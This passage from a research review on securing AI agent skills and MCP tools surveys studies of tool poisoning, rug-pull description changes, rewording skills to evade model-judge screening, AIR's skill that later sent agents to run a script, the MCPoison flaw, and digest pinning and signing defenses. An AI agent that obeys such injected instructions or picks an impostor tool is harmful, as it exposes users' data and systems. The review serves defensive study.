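Saha and colleagues then reworded or repositioned the instructions in four ways. Appealing directly to the model judge made little difference, and 36.5% of the skills avoided a malicious verdict. Two kinds of rewording raised the share to 66.3% and 73.9%. The most successful method exploited a judge that did not read long files to the end. Every skill using it avoided a malicious verdict, and the screening rated 87.1% of them clean.

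The lower end of the study's headline range, 36.5% to 100%, is therefore less than five percentage points above the result for plain language. Many of the skills that escaped blocking would still have carried a warning. The study measured verdicts and did not check whether an agent would follow the reworded instructions. The upper end reflects a serious fault, but registries can fix it by having the judge read the whole file, in several parts if necessary.

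The gap between detecting a skill and blocking it is harder to close. If the registry had also blocked suspicious skills, it would have stopped all 94 plainly worded ones. But 37.8% of ClawHub's skills had a suspicious verdict in May 2026, and blocking them all would probably remove mostly harmless skills.

Wording also affects which skill an agent picks after review. In another experiment, Saha and colleagues added one sentence to a skill's description, such as a claim about its reliability, and offered agents the original and altered versions, which did exactly the same thing. Across four models, the agents chose the altered version in 77.6% of trials, compared with about half expected if they had no preference. A reviewer who ignores self-praise as harmless advertising may therefore approve text that makes agents favor a skill.

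### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with what their code did. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. 2,170 of the tools had no description. Among the remaining 17,030, the researchers' automated checker found 1,907 whose description did not match the code. Those tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

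About three quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's main function. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code could do. In a more extreme case, a tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. The other quarter involved side effects missing from the description, such as changing files or sending data to an outside service.

Most of these mismatches could be honest mistakes. A developer can change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature and never finish it. Shi and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of cause, so the 35% is not the share of servers that are malicious. Still, a reviewer who reads only the descriptions will often misunderstand what a server does, even when its author is honest.

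The checker gathers each tool's code, including the functions it calls, and has a language model compare it with the description. The model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In a test on 400 tools that people had checked by hand, the model found only 47.2% of the real mismatches when asked whether the description and code were consistent. It found all of them when asked whether the two were inconsistent, but 21.2% of its findings were false alarms.

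Shi and colleagues therefore ask both questions and have the model settle any conflict between the answers. The answers conflicted for 38% of the 400 tools. With this method, the checker found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 96% of its findings were correct. Anyone who uses a model as a judge could take the same precaution by running a few more queries.

The 97.5% is too high for the survey as a whole, because half the 400 tools came from those the checker had flagged and half from those it had passed. In the survey it passed far more tools than it flagged, which gave it more chances to miss something. Five of the 200 passed tools in the sample turned out to be mismatches, or 2.5%. If the same was true of all 15,123 tools that the checker passed, it missed about 378. It also made about 1,831 correct findings, which is 96% of 1,907. So:

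share of mismatches found = 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

By this estimate, about 13% of the tools with descriptions had a mismatch, while the checker flagged 11.2%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

Ordinary security scanners were much worse at this task. Of the 197 real mismatches in the sample, Agent Scan, a scanner made for MCP, flagged 50, and Semgrep, a general code scanner, flagged 5. The comparison favours the researchers' own checker because it helped select the sample, but the low counts suggest that a clean result from such a scanner is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

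The comparison is useful only if the published code is what the server actually runs, which a reviewer cannot confirm for a remote server.

### A skill that passed and then changed

The security company AIR tested what happens when a skill depends on something outside the reviewed files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR built a skill for designing web pages with a real Google tool. The skill sent the agent for setup instructions to a web address that AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that skills.sh uses, all rated the skill safe.

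AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared to have those stars itself. AIR also advertised it on Instagram. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. The Hacker News points out that nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the figure to AIR alone. AIR had a commercial reason to publicise the test, because it was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills. By September it had raised $50 million for a product that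 checks skills and MCP servers, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

Others have confirmed the parts that matter most for reviewers. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission, the maintainers' review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file. Its instructions would have been good practice for a new and fast-changing tool, and the only thing wrong was where the link led.

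The Hacker News also confirms that the scanners examine only the files in the package, so they could not have checked the later page. Real attackers had been using outside pages the same way for months.

An attacker can also run a fixed scanner and keep revising a skill until it passes. The security company Trail of Bits made this point about three weeks before AIR's report, after getting test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. A publisher's clean scan result may therefore follow many failed attempts.

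Reviewers can open each link, find out who controls the address, and reject a skill that tells the agent to follow instructions from a page its publisher doesn't own. They can also ask the publisher to put the linked material in the package, where a digest can cover it. If the skill needs a live page, the reviewer is approving whoever runs that page as well as its current text.

### Approving by habit

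The last person to review an artifact is often the user, who may have to answer many approval requests during ordinary work. After a long run of harmless requests, people tend to approve without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

The evidence that approval fatigue affects agent security is mostly indirect. Koc and colleagues cite studies in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from code-checking tools. Those warnings resemble the ones agents produce but appeared in a different setting. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) told a coding agent not to ask again about an ordinary step, and that approval usually covered a harmful step later on. Because the researchers chose the option themselves, the experiment shows what one careless approval can permit, but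 not how many users would give it.

Users can reasonably expect a warning to be a false alarm, because malicious artifacts are rare. Suppose a registry screens 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, which is close to the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. If the screening flagged 95% of the malicious skills and 5% of the harmless ones, it would raise 152 correct warnings and 4,992 false ones. A user who dismissed every warning would be right 97% of the time. The other 8 malicious skills would get through without a warning.

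More warnings would make this worse. Instead, a company can have a small team review skills and offer only the approved ones in an internal catalogue, so that individual users face fewer of these decisions. The Hacker News recommends such a single controlled source. The team would still get false alarms, but it would have time to investigate them, and everyone in the company would benefit from each investigation.

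### Why later controls inherit a bad approval

Review still catches a good deal despite these failures. Saha and colleagues' screening raised at least a warning about every plainly worded attack. According to Unit 42, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal after the first large campaigns and has since removed those campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious. Attackers who must reword instructions, move them to an outside page or wait before acting have more work to do and more chances to make a mistake.

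Review is also the only control that assesses what a text means. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, observe that the usual defences for software packages can verify that a skill is intact but can't assess its descriptions or predict how a model will interpret them. They propose that registries check skills in two steps at admission. Fixed rules would cover signatures, digests and version numbers, and a language model would then assess whether the skill's description, permissions and instructions are consistent with each other.

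If that judgement is wrong, the controls that follow will preserve the mistake. A host that pins a poisoned text by storing its digest will keep accepting it. In the process that Koc and colleagues describe for ClawHub, signing is a proposed final step after the verdict, so a skill that the model judge wrongly passed would receive a valid signature. A public log would then hold an accurate and permanent record that the registry had approved it.

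These controls may even make a bad approval more convincing. People who installed AIR's skill could see a popular collection and a clean scan, but neither meant that anyone had checked the page behind the link. A signature or log entry could similarly mislead users who take it as a sign of safety.

Reviewers can limit the damage from a mistaken approval by recording what they examined: the exact text, the linked pages, the code if they had it, the versions of the scanners and models, and the date. When somebody finds a mistake, the registry can then look for other artifacts that passed for the same reason. Digest and signature checks do not reveal these mistakes, so someone still has to re-examine approved artifacts, either after a user's report or through repeated audits with penalties for auditors who approve bad artifacts.

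## Pinning the approved text and asking again when it changes

A host pins an artifact by storing a digest of the approved text and comparing the digest of every later copy with it. The host needs no help from the publisher, and computing a digest takes a fraction of a second. The harder parts are deciding what the digest should cover and keeping requests for renewed approval rare enough that people still read them.

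### From tool list to stored digest

For a tool, pinning works like this:

1. The host takes the tool's name, description and input schema from the list the server has sent.
2. It rewrites them in one fixed byte form. Servers send tool lists in JSON, a text format in which the same content can appear with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces. Such differences would change the digest, so the host sorts the fields alphabetically and removes optional spaces.
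3. It computes the SHA-256 digest of the result.
4. When the user approves the tool, the host stores the digest and the text with the approval.
5. Each time a tool list arrives, the host repeats the first three steps and compares the new digest with the stored one.
6. If they match, the host passes the definition to the model. Otherwise it blocks the tool, or shows the user both versions and asks again.

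FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting*, documentation for a toolkit for building MCP servers, demonstrates the computation on a harmless tool named "greet", which takes a person's name and returns a greeting. Slightly simplified, and with the description included, its fixed form is:

```
{"description":"Say hello.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"name":{"type":"string"}},"required":["name"],"type":"object"},"name":"greet"}
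```

If the publisher changes "hello" to "hi", the tool still does the same thing, but its digest changes, so the host asks again. It would ask the same way if the publisher had added a paragraph of hidden instructions. Because a digest can't show what changed or how much, the host should keep the approved text and highlight the difference for the user.

The comparison has to happen before the new text reaches the model. A host that checks only when the model calls a tool is too late, because the model has already read the text. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a small program that sits between the host and the server, hides a changed tool from the model, and refuses calls to it until somebody has decided whether to approve the change. With its checks switched on, the program added about half a millisecond to each call.

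### What the digest has to cover

FastMCP's basic digest covers a tool's name, version and input schema, but not its description. That is enough to check whether old calls will still work, but it would not detect the change from "hello" to "hi" or a poisoned description. FastMCP suggests adding the description when a model relies on it to choose tools. Agents choose tools this way, so a digest meant for security should always include the description.

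Pinning a digest of the description alone is also not enough, because it misses changes to the tool's inputs. Invariant Labs' scanner mcp-scan, now Snyk's Agent Scan, used to pin descriptions this way. Ameur and colleagues tested it with a server that kept a file-reading tool's name and description but changed its inputs, dropping a restriction on the files and adding a field for an outside web address. The scanner gave no warning. Later versions no longer pin anything.

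The input schema also contains prose. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that each input can have its own description, which the model reads as it fills in a call. The safest pin covers everything the server sends about a tool that the model reads or the host relies on, including its title and annotations.

The host should also pin where the definition comes from. Kraishan recommends that clients store a remote server's address and an installed package's digest on first use, and alert the user if either changes. Such an alert would have reached users of the 370 registry servers that moved to a different host under the same name.

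### Skills and everything they depend on

To pin a skill, the host needs a digest of every file in its folder. It can list these digests in alphabetical order of file path and then compute a digest of the list. This catches an edited script or an added document even if SKILL.md is unchanged, but it misses changes outside the folder. The skill that AIR used in its test would have matched its digest throughout, because AIR changed only the linked page.

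A host cannot find all of a skill's dependencies by reading SKILL.md. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 549 skills from public repositories, 530 of them OpenAI's and 19 Anthropic's. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named every file by its path in SKILL.md. In 67 skills, links led to files outside the skill's folder. No skill listed its dependencies in its header, which has no standard field for them. The audit only searched the text, so it doesn't show which files an agent would open, but it does show that publishers rarely provide a complete list.

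Zhu and Wang's proposed system, ClosureBound, pins the whole "closure" of a skill, meaning everything it depends on directly or through something else. The process has four stages:

1. Starting from the skill, a program follows its links to files, other skills, code packages, tool definitions, AI models and outside services. It records an exact version or digest for each, and refuses to continue if a dependency is given only as "the latest version".
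2. It also records how the parts connect, because a skill that runs a package inside an isolated helper differs from one that runs it directly. All these records go into a single digest.
3. The user's approval applies to that digest and to a limit on what the skill may do, such as one payment to one named recipient.
4. Just before the payment or other action takes effect, the system traces the dependencies again. If anything differs, it refuses or asks for a new approval.

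Zhu and Wang describe a skill that pays an invoice with the help of a second skill for bank transfers. The user approves the payment while the helper is at version 2.1. The helper then updates itself to version 2.2, which changes the recipient. The main skill's folder does not change, so its own digest still matches, but the digest of the closure, which also covers the helper, does not.

Zhu and Wang tested ClosureBound on 32 unsafe cases and 8 harmless ones that they wrote, and compared it with versions that left out some of its checks.

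| What the system checked | Unsafe cases allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The skill's own statements about itself | 32 |
| A digest of the skill alone | 26 |
| All dependencies, when the skill was loaded | 20 |
| The action, at the moment it took effect | 16 |
| Dependencies and action, in advance only | 8 |
| ClosureBound | 0 |

ClosureBound also handled the eight harmless cases correctly. These figures are not detection rates, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases together with the program and chose them to expose the checks that each weaker version lacked. The tests used invented records instead of real package managers or MCP servers, and the code is not public. The differences between the versions in the table are still informative. Checking every dependency at loading left 20 unsafe cases, because some dependencies changed later and some attacks altered the action itself.

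The strict rule about exact versions would be awkward for many existing skills. If a skill sends the agent to a live web page, the system would have to refuse the skill or require a new approval after every edit to the page. Publishers could avoid this by including the material in the skill's folder and pinning the versions of the packages they use.

### Signed and numbered definitions

A host that pins definitions on its own can detect that one has changed, but it can't tell whether the publisher intended the change. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), notes that the protocol does not require any cryptographic check of a server's identity or content.

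Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to fill this gap. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the publisher gives each definition a version number, lists the permissions the tool needs, and signs the whole with a private key. The client rejects a definition whose signature is invalid. It then compares a valid one with the version the user approved:

- If the number and digest are both the same, the approval stands.
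- If the number is the same but the digest differs, the client reports tampering and asks again. The signature has already passed by this point, so the publisher, or someone with the publisher's key, must have changed the text without renumbering it.
- If the number is higher, the client asks the user to approve the new version.
- If the number is lower, the client logs a warning and leaves the decision to the host's own policy.

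Bhatt and colleagues also suggest adding to the tool's definition a digest of its API contract, a formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. If the publisher changes the contract, the definition changes too, and the user has to approve it again. This would reveal some changes behind an unchanged description, but code can change while the contract stays the same. In one of their examples, a wallpaper tool starts uploading financial documents while its version number stays at 1.0. The digest checks would catch this only if the tool's definition or contract had also changed.

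Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but no measurements. They expect difficulties with key management, the wording of repeated approval requests, and adoption. Publishers and hosts would both have to support ETDI before it protected anyone, but a host can start pinning on its own.

### MCPoison: an approval tied to a name

A flaw in the coding agent Cursor showed what can happen when a host records a user's approval but not what was approved. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) named the flaw MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*, whose title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

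A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers for Cursor to start, with a name and a start command for each. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but tied the approval only to its name. Anyone who could edit the file could therefore get approval for a harmless command and replace it afterwards. When researchers demonstrated this, the replacement command gave them remote access to the user's computer, and Cursor ran it without a prompt every time the user opened the project.

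The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or the user's own copy of the file. On a programming team, many people have that permission, and so does anyone who steals one of their accounts. Tenable, a security company, reports that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days later, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as vulnerable. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval request.

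This fix covers the command that starts a server. It does not cover the tool descriptions that the server sends once it is running, which can change without altering the project's file.

### Which hosts and toolkits pin definitions

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed what eight products do when an approved tool starts accepting more inputs. They ran four of them against a test server, read the source code of a fifth, and relied on documentation for the other three.

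| Product | Response to the changed tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python | Pass on the new definition without comparing it | Tested |
| Vercel AI SDK | Silent by default; an optional check reports the change | Tested |
| VS Code | Keeps the approval, which follows the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
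| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Not documented | Documentation |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | No warning, because it compared only descriptions | Tested |

None of the eight clients is known to ask the user again when the approved text changes. Claude Desktop and Cursor might do so without documenting it, since outsiders cannot read their code. But VS Code and Claude Code both attach permissions to a tool's name. The same design choice caused MCPoison, where approval was attached to a server's name.

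Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven frameworks that developers use to build their own agents, and also tested the OpenAI API without a framework. By default, none of the twelve setups compared a tool description with an earlier copy. They all request the tool list at most once per session, so a digest held only in memory would have nothing to match against, and the host has to save it between sessions.

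Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of rug-pull protection to the maintainers of the MCP development kit, who replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls". That review would miss much of what a changed description can do, because a person who checks a call sees the tool and its inputs but not the new sentence that led the model to make the call. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the call went to a trusted tool and only the recipient was wrong.

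Some software does support pinning:

- The Vercel AI SDK's optional check covers the description, input schema and title, according to source code reproduced by Socket, a company that monitors software packages. The developer has to store the approved digests and decide what happens after a mismatch.
- zeph-mcp, part of a small agent toolkit, computes a digest of each tool's name, description and schema and compares it when the agent reconnects.
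- ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* shows how to record the digests of tool schemas before an assistant goes into service and block its calls if a schema later differs.

All three serve developers. An ordinary user of a finished assistant cannot turn them on.

### How many renewed approvals to expect

The registry census allows a rough estimate of the burden. Across 37,160 steps from one version of a server's entry to the next, Kraishan counted 4,909 changes to the description:

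4,909 ÷ 37,160 ≈ 0.13

That is about 13 changes per 100 releases. A company that uses 50 servers, each with two releases a month, would have to renew about 13 approvals a month.

One person could manage that, but the estimate is too low for tool definitions. Kraishan counted changes to the one short summary that the registry keeps for each server, and a server can have dozens of tools.

Ameur and colleagues measured those definitions directly by installing 604 releases of 39 server packages and requesting each release's tool list. They then compared successive releases, which gave 565 pairs. A host that pinned the whole definition of each tool would have asked for 2,004 renewed approvals, or about 3.5 per pair. At that rate, the company with 100 releases a month would face about 355 requests a month, in addition to approvals for newly added tools.

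The rate differed greatly between publishers. The official reference servers produced 109 requests over 337 pairs, about one for every three releases. The popular third-party servers produced 1,895 over 228 pairs, more than eight per release. One of them added the same two inputs to 37 tools. The study took at most 20 releases of each package, so some pairs may span several releases, in which case the true rate per release would be lower.

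A host can interrupt less often by asking once per release and listing all the changes together. The company would then get at most 100 requests a month, though some would be long. Waiting before the first approval may also help, because among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed, half made their first change on the day of publication and three quarters within a week.

Another way to reduce the burden is to ask only about changes that give the agent more power. Ameur and colleagues' rule requires new approval when the new schema would let the agent send something the old one would have rejected, but not when the schema only becomes stricter. For example, one release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an input for choosing the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the release would have passed a compatibility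 test. But a user's restrictions on commands might not hold under a different interpreter.

This rule produced 645 approval requests, 68% fewer than pinning the whole definition. Much of the reduction came from ignoring descriptions, which is a serious gap if the threat is tool poisoning. Of the 2,004 requests under full pinning, 807 concerned only a description or title. Adding those back gives about 1,450 requests, and more if some of the stricter schemas also came with new descriptions. So a host that wants to catch poisoned text would avoid at most a little over a quarter of the requests.

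A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tried missed too many attacks to approve changes without human review. It looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length, and it flagged 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that referred to another tool for a legitimate reason. Such a scanner could help to decide which changes a person should read first.

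### What an unchanged digest can hide

Many hosts that pin would rely on trust on first use, which means accepting whatever text the server sends first as correct. If that text is already poisoned, pinning doesn't help, and whether the attack succeeds depends largely on the model. Across the 18 models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, attack success rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%.

A company can improve on trust on first use by sending employees' hosts the digests that its reviewers recorded. If a server shows the reviewers one text and an employee another, the employee's host will detect the difference on the first connection. Distributing the digests does not correct the reviewers' mistakes.

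Pinning also fails when the server changes its behaviour but not its text. Ameur and colleagues included this case in a set of staged attacks, replacing the model with a script that always obeyed the attacker. Full pinning blocked all four attacks that altered a tool's schema, but neither it nor any other rule they tried stopped the attack that altered only the server's behaviour. Zhu and Wang acknowledge the same limit for ClosureBound, noting that "a stable URL does not prove an unchanged backend".

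A host that also pinned installed packages could have asked for a new approval when postmark-mcp began copying emails. But the update would have looked routine to the user, and only someone who compared the code would have had a reason to refuse it. For a remote server, the host would have to test the server's answers instead of pinning a package.

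## Signing artifacts and checking who published them

When a text changes, a signature shows which key approved the new version, which a pinned digest can't do. To link that key to a publisher, the host needs a policy, set by the user or their company, that names the keys or accounts allowed to sign for each publisher.

A signature is of little use without a policy on which keys to accept. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the package with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. A policy that accepted only Postmark's key would have blocked every version at installation, including the clean ones. But somebody would first have had to find out which key Postmark used.

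A host could also use signatures to reduce approval requests, by accepting every new version signed by an approved publisher and asking the user only about the rest. This would let the publisher, or anyone who stole the publisher's key, poison a description without triggering a request. It is safer for the host to keep pinning and to show the signer's identity each time it asks for a new approval.

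### Long-lived keys and login identities

Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, divide signing tools into two families. Older tools such as GPG rely on a key pair that the publisher keeps for years. The verifier needs the publisher's public key from a reliable source. The verifier then checks that the signature matches the file, that the key has not expired and that the publisher has not withdrawn it.

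This gives the publisher a secret to protect for years. According to Sigstore, an open project for signing software, publishers with long-term certificates must also re-sign everything before a certificate expires, and withdrawing certificates doesn't scale well.

Sigstore's own method replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The publisher's signing program creates a new key pair.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google, which issues a token. The token contains an email address or, if an automated build does the signing, details of that build.
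3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to the identity.
4. The program signs the artifact and uploads the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, which returns a signed record of the time.

In Sigstore's *Threat Model*, the verifier already has Sigstore's public keys and a policy that names the expected signer. It checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names this signer, and that the signature matches the artifact. It also checks that the time recorded in the log falls within the certificate's validity period. A signature made in that period remains valid after the certificate expires, so the publisher can delete the private key right after signing.

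Developers made 46 million signatures with Sigstore in the 13 months after its public release in 2021, according to Kalu and colleagues. They interviewed 17 security practitioners, who found Sigstore easier than managing keys but had trouble fitting it into existing systems, and some had privacy concerns. The sample came largely from the researchers' own contacts, so the interviews show what kinds of problems arise but not how common they are.

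With Sigstore, the publisher's login becomes the weak point. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, its certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as enough proof of identity. Anyone who takes over a publisher's GitHub account can therefore get a genuine certificate in the publisher's name. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) proposes DiVerify, which attaches evidence about how the signing took place, including a measurement of the software used. Verifiers could then set policies that require more than a single login.

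The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, a directory of agents and MCP servers, supports Sigstore as an option. It stores signatures separately from the records they cover (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025, *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*), so an auditor can sign the same record as its publisher, and a company could accept only records that both have signed. The directory accepts unsigned records and lets each client decide whether to use them.

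### Admitting a server with a signed document

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an addition to MCP that applies signing to live servers. Metere's employer, Enclawed, built it so that its agent could use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without gaining access to every tool they offer.

A server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. It gives the server's identity, publisher and version, the key used to sign the document, and a clearance level. The clearance level indicates the most sensitive data that may be sent to the server, and ranges from public through internal and confidential to more restricted grades. The document can also list the web hosts where it is valid.

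The host keeps its own list of trusted public keys, called the trust root, with the clearance levels that each key may vouch for. In the stricter of Enclawed's two editions, the software locks this list at startup so that nothing can add a key while the agent is running. Before the host uses a server, it makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document is readable and declares that it describes an MCP server.
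2. It has a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows this key to vouch for the stated clearance level.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The clearance level is high enough for the planned use.
8. If the document lists web hosts, the server is on one of them.

The fifth check prevents a supplier from raising its own trust level. If the operator trusts a supplier's key only up to "internal", the host will reject a document from that supplier marked "restricted", even if its signature is valid.

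Even after all eight checks pass, the agent can call only the tools on a list that the operator keeps for each server. The host refuses calls to any other tool before it sends anything. In the Gmail example, the list includes tools for searching messages and creating drafts. If injected instructions lead the model to request a tool called "delete_everything", the host blocks the call, even if the server advertises that tool.

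The host records each decision in a log where every entry depends on the one before, which exposes later edits. The log has separate event types for connections the host allowed, refused or flagged with a warning, and for tools it refused. It has none for permitted tool calls, so an investigator would need another record to find out what the agent did with its allowed tools. Enclawed's stricter edition blocks servers that fail a check, while its open edition warns and lets the host decide whether to continue.

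Metere reports that the system passed all 48 of its automated tests. In these tests, it refused 31 disguised tool names without any network traffic and rejected 12 invalid documents, each at the expected check. In a larger test, the language model Llama 3.2 produced 14,378 forged documents and 27,025 different tool names that were not on the allowed list. The host rejected all of them.

The large test counts add little to the small ones. The host requires an exact match with the list, so the 27,025 names all tested the same comparison. The model had no trusted private key, so it could not have produced a valid signature. The smaller set of attacks was more useful because it showed that an earlier version accepted a document from a web host it was not meant for, so Metere added the eighth check.

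That check still depends on an optional field. If a document lists no web hosts, an attacker can copy it from the genuine server and publish it on another one, and its signature will remain valid. The host has some protection because it calls tools only on servers the operator has registered.

The method was also tested on Google's live Gmail server, where the host forwarded an allowed call and blocked one that was not on the tool list. Google publishes no signed document of this kind. For servers without one, Enclawed skips the document check and relies on its own signed configuration file, so the Gmail test mainly covered the tool list.

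The signed document contains neither the tool descriptions nor digests of them, so a server could rewrite every description and still pass all eight checks. A host would need to pin the descriptions as well. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor that records each tool's definition the first time it sees the tool after admission, which is trust on first use again. The design also doesn't cover servers that misuse their allowed tools, and it doesn't inspect the data that passes through those tools.

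### A tool's name does not identify its provider

MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how often this leads a model to call the wrong provider's tool. They connected an agent to a legitimate server with a tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and to an attacker's server with one competing tool.

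The attacker's tool had either the genuine tool's name or an unrelated one. Its description was unrelated, copied from the genuine tool, or rewritten to claim official approval. Its inputs either suited the task or did not. The researchers tested each of the 12 resulting versions 50 times on each of five models, using ten wordings of the same request, for a total of 3,000 trials. The table shows how often the models chose the attacker's tool in five of the versions.

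| Attacker's tool | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claims approval, suitable inputs | 20% | 4% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, suitable inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Same name, claims approval, suitable inputs | 100% | 96% | 100% | 70% | 26% |

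A copied name alone did almost no harm, and adding the copied description made no difference while the tool's inputs were wrong for the task. When the inputs also fit the task, most models chose the attacker's tool nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use, in 94% of trials with the copied description and 74% with the claim of approval. Across the last two rows, the five models chose the genuine tool without asking in 2 of 500 trials.

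The 100% rates may depend on something else in the setup, perhaps the order of the tools. When the name, description and inputs all match, the model has almost nothing to distinguish the tools by, and a random choice would pick the attacker's tool only half the time. A different setup might produce a lower rate, but the model still couldn't reliably identify the legitimate tool.

More careful wording by users would not have solved the problem. Half of the ten wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, yet three models chose the attacker's tool in every trial of the fourth version. The third row shows that the attacker doesn't need to copy the name. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that version with five different unrelated names, the average for GPT-5.4 rose from 4% to about 25%, and the results varied greatly by name.

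The experiment used one task and assumed that the user had already connected the attacker's server, so the rates do not predict how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. But they show why the host should not leave the choice of provider to the model. The host can identify which connection each tool came from, so it can tie a task to an approved server and reject a tool with the same name from any other.

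A signature helps the host confirm that the approved server belongs to the intended provider. Checking only that every tool has a valid signature would not help, because an attacker could sign their own tool too.

### Which registry delivered a package

Sigstore identifies who signed a package but not where the user got it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) points out that if a publisher uploads the same signed package to two registries, both copies have identical signatures. This leaves room for dependency confusion, an attack in which someone uploads a package to a public registry with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number. An installer that searches both registries may pick the attacker's package. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

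McCann's remedy is to have the registry sign each package as well. After the publisher signs, the registry checks that signature, recomputes the digest of the contents, confirms that the publisher may use the package's name prefix, and adds its own signature. The user lists in a project file which registry is responsible for each prefix, along with the fingerprint of that registry's key. The installer rejects any package signed by a registry other than the one listed for its prefix. The checks took a few milliseconds in McCann's tests.

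McCann compared eight package systems, including npm and the Python Package Index. None of them required both the publisher and the registry to sign packages and also enforced those signatures at installation. NuGet, Microsoft's system for .NET software, came closest, but its registry signature is optional and the installer does not check it by default.

McCann also offers a proof that an attacker would need both to tamper with the user's configuration and to steal the registry's private key. The proof fails if the fingerprint is stored in the same project file as the other settings, because an attacker who can edit that file can replace the fingerprint with one for their own registry instead of stealing a key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate, protected file, which would prevent this.

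Registry signatures would not have stopped postmark-mcp. npm delivered the package that users requested, so npm's signature would have been valid. The users wrongly assumed that Postmark had published the package.

### Signing each request to use a tool

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed "tool-use manifests" for MCP. Each manifest records a single request by the model to use a tool. It does not contain the server's tool descriptions.

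When the model requests a tool call, a program writes a manifest listing the user's task, the tool, the permitted scope and the time. If the manifest complies with the company's rules, the program signs it with a protected key. Another check confirms the signature before the tool runs. This prevents anyone from altering a request on its way to the tool or resending an old one.

In tests with deliberately invalid requests, the full system wrongly accepted 0.8% of them. Without signing, it accepted 18.7%. Without the check on the request's age, it accepted 11.4%, and its detection of repeated requests fell from 99.1% to 22.8%.

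These results are weak evidence of what would happen in real use. The main workloads were artificial, and the paper's list of settings still has placeholders where the signature scheme and the number of runs should be. Also, about a fifth of all verifications failed, partly because notices of revoked keys reached the verifiers late.

The proposal would do little against tool poisoning. Jamshidi and colleagues' system would have signed the misdirected email in Invariant Labs' experiment too, unless one of its rules compared the recipient with the user's instructions. To protect the tool descriptions, publishers would have to sign them, as they would under ETDI.

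### Signed cards

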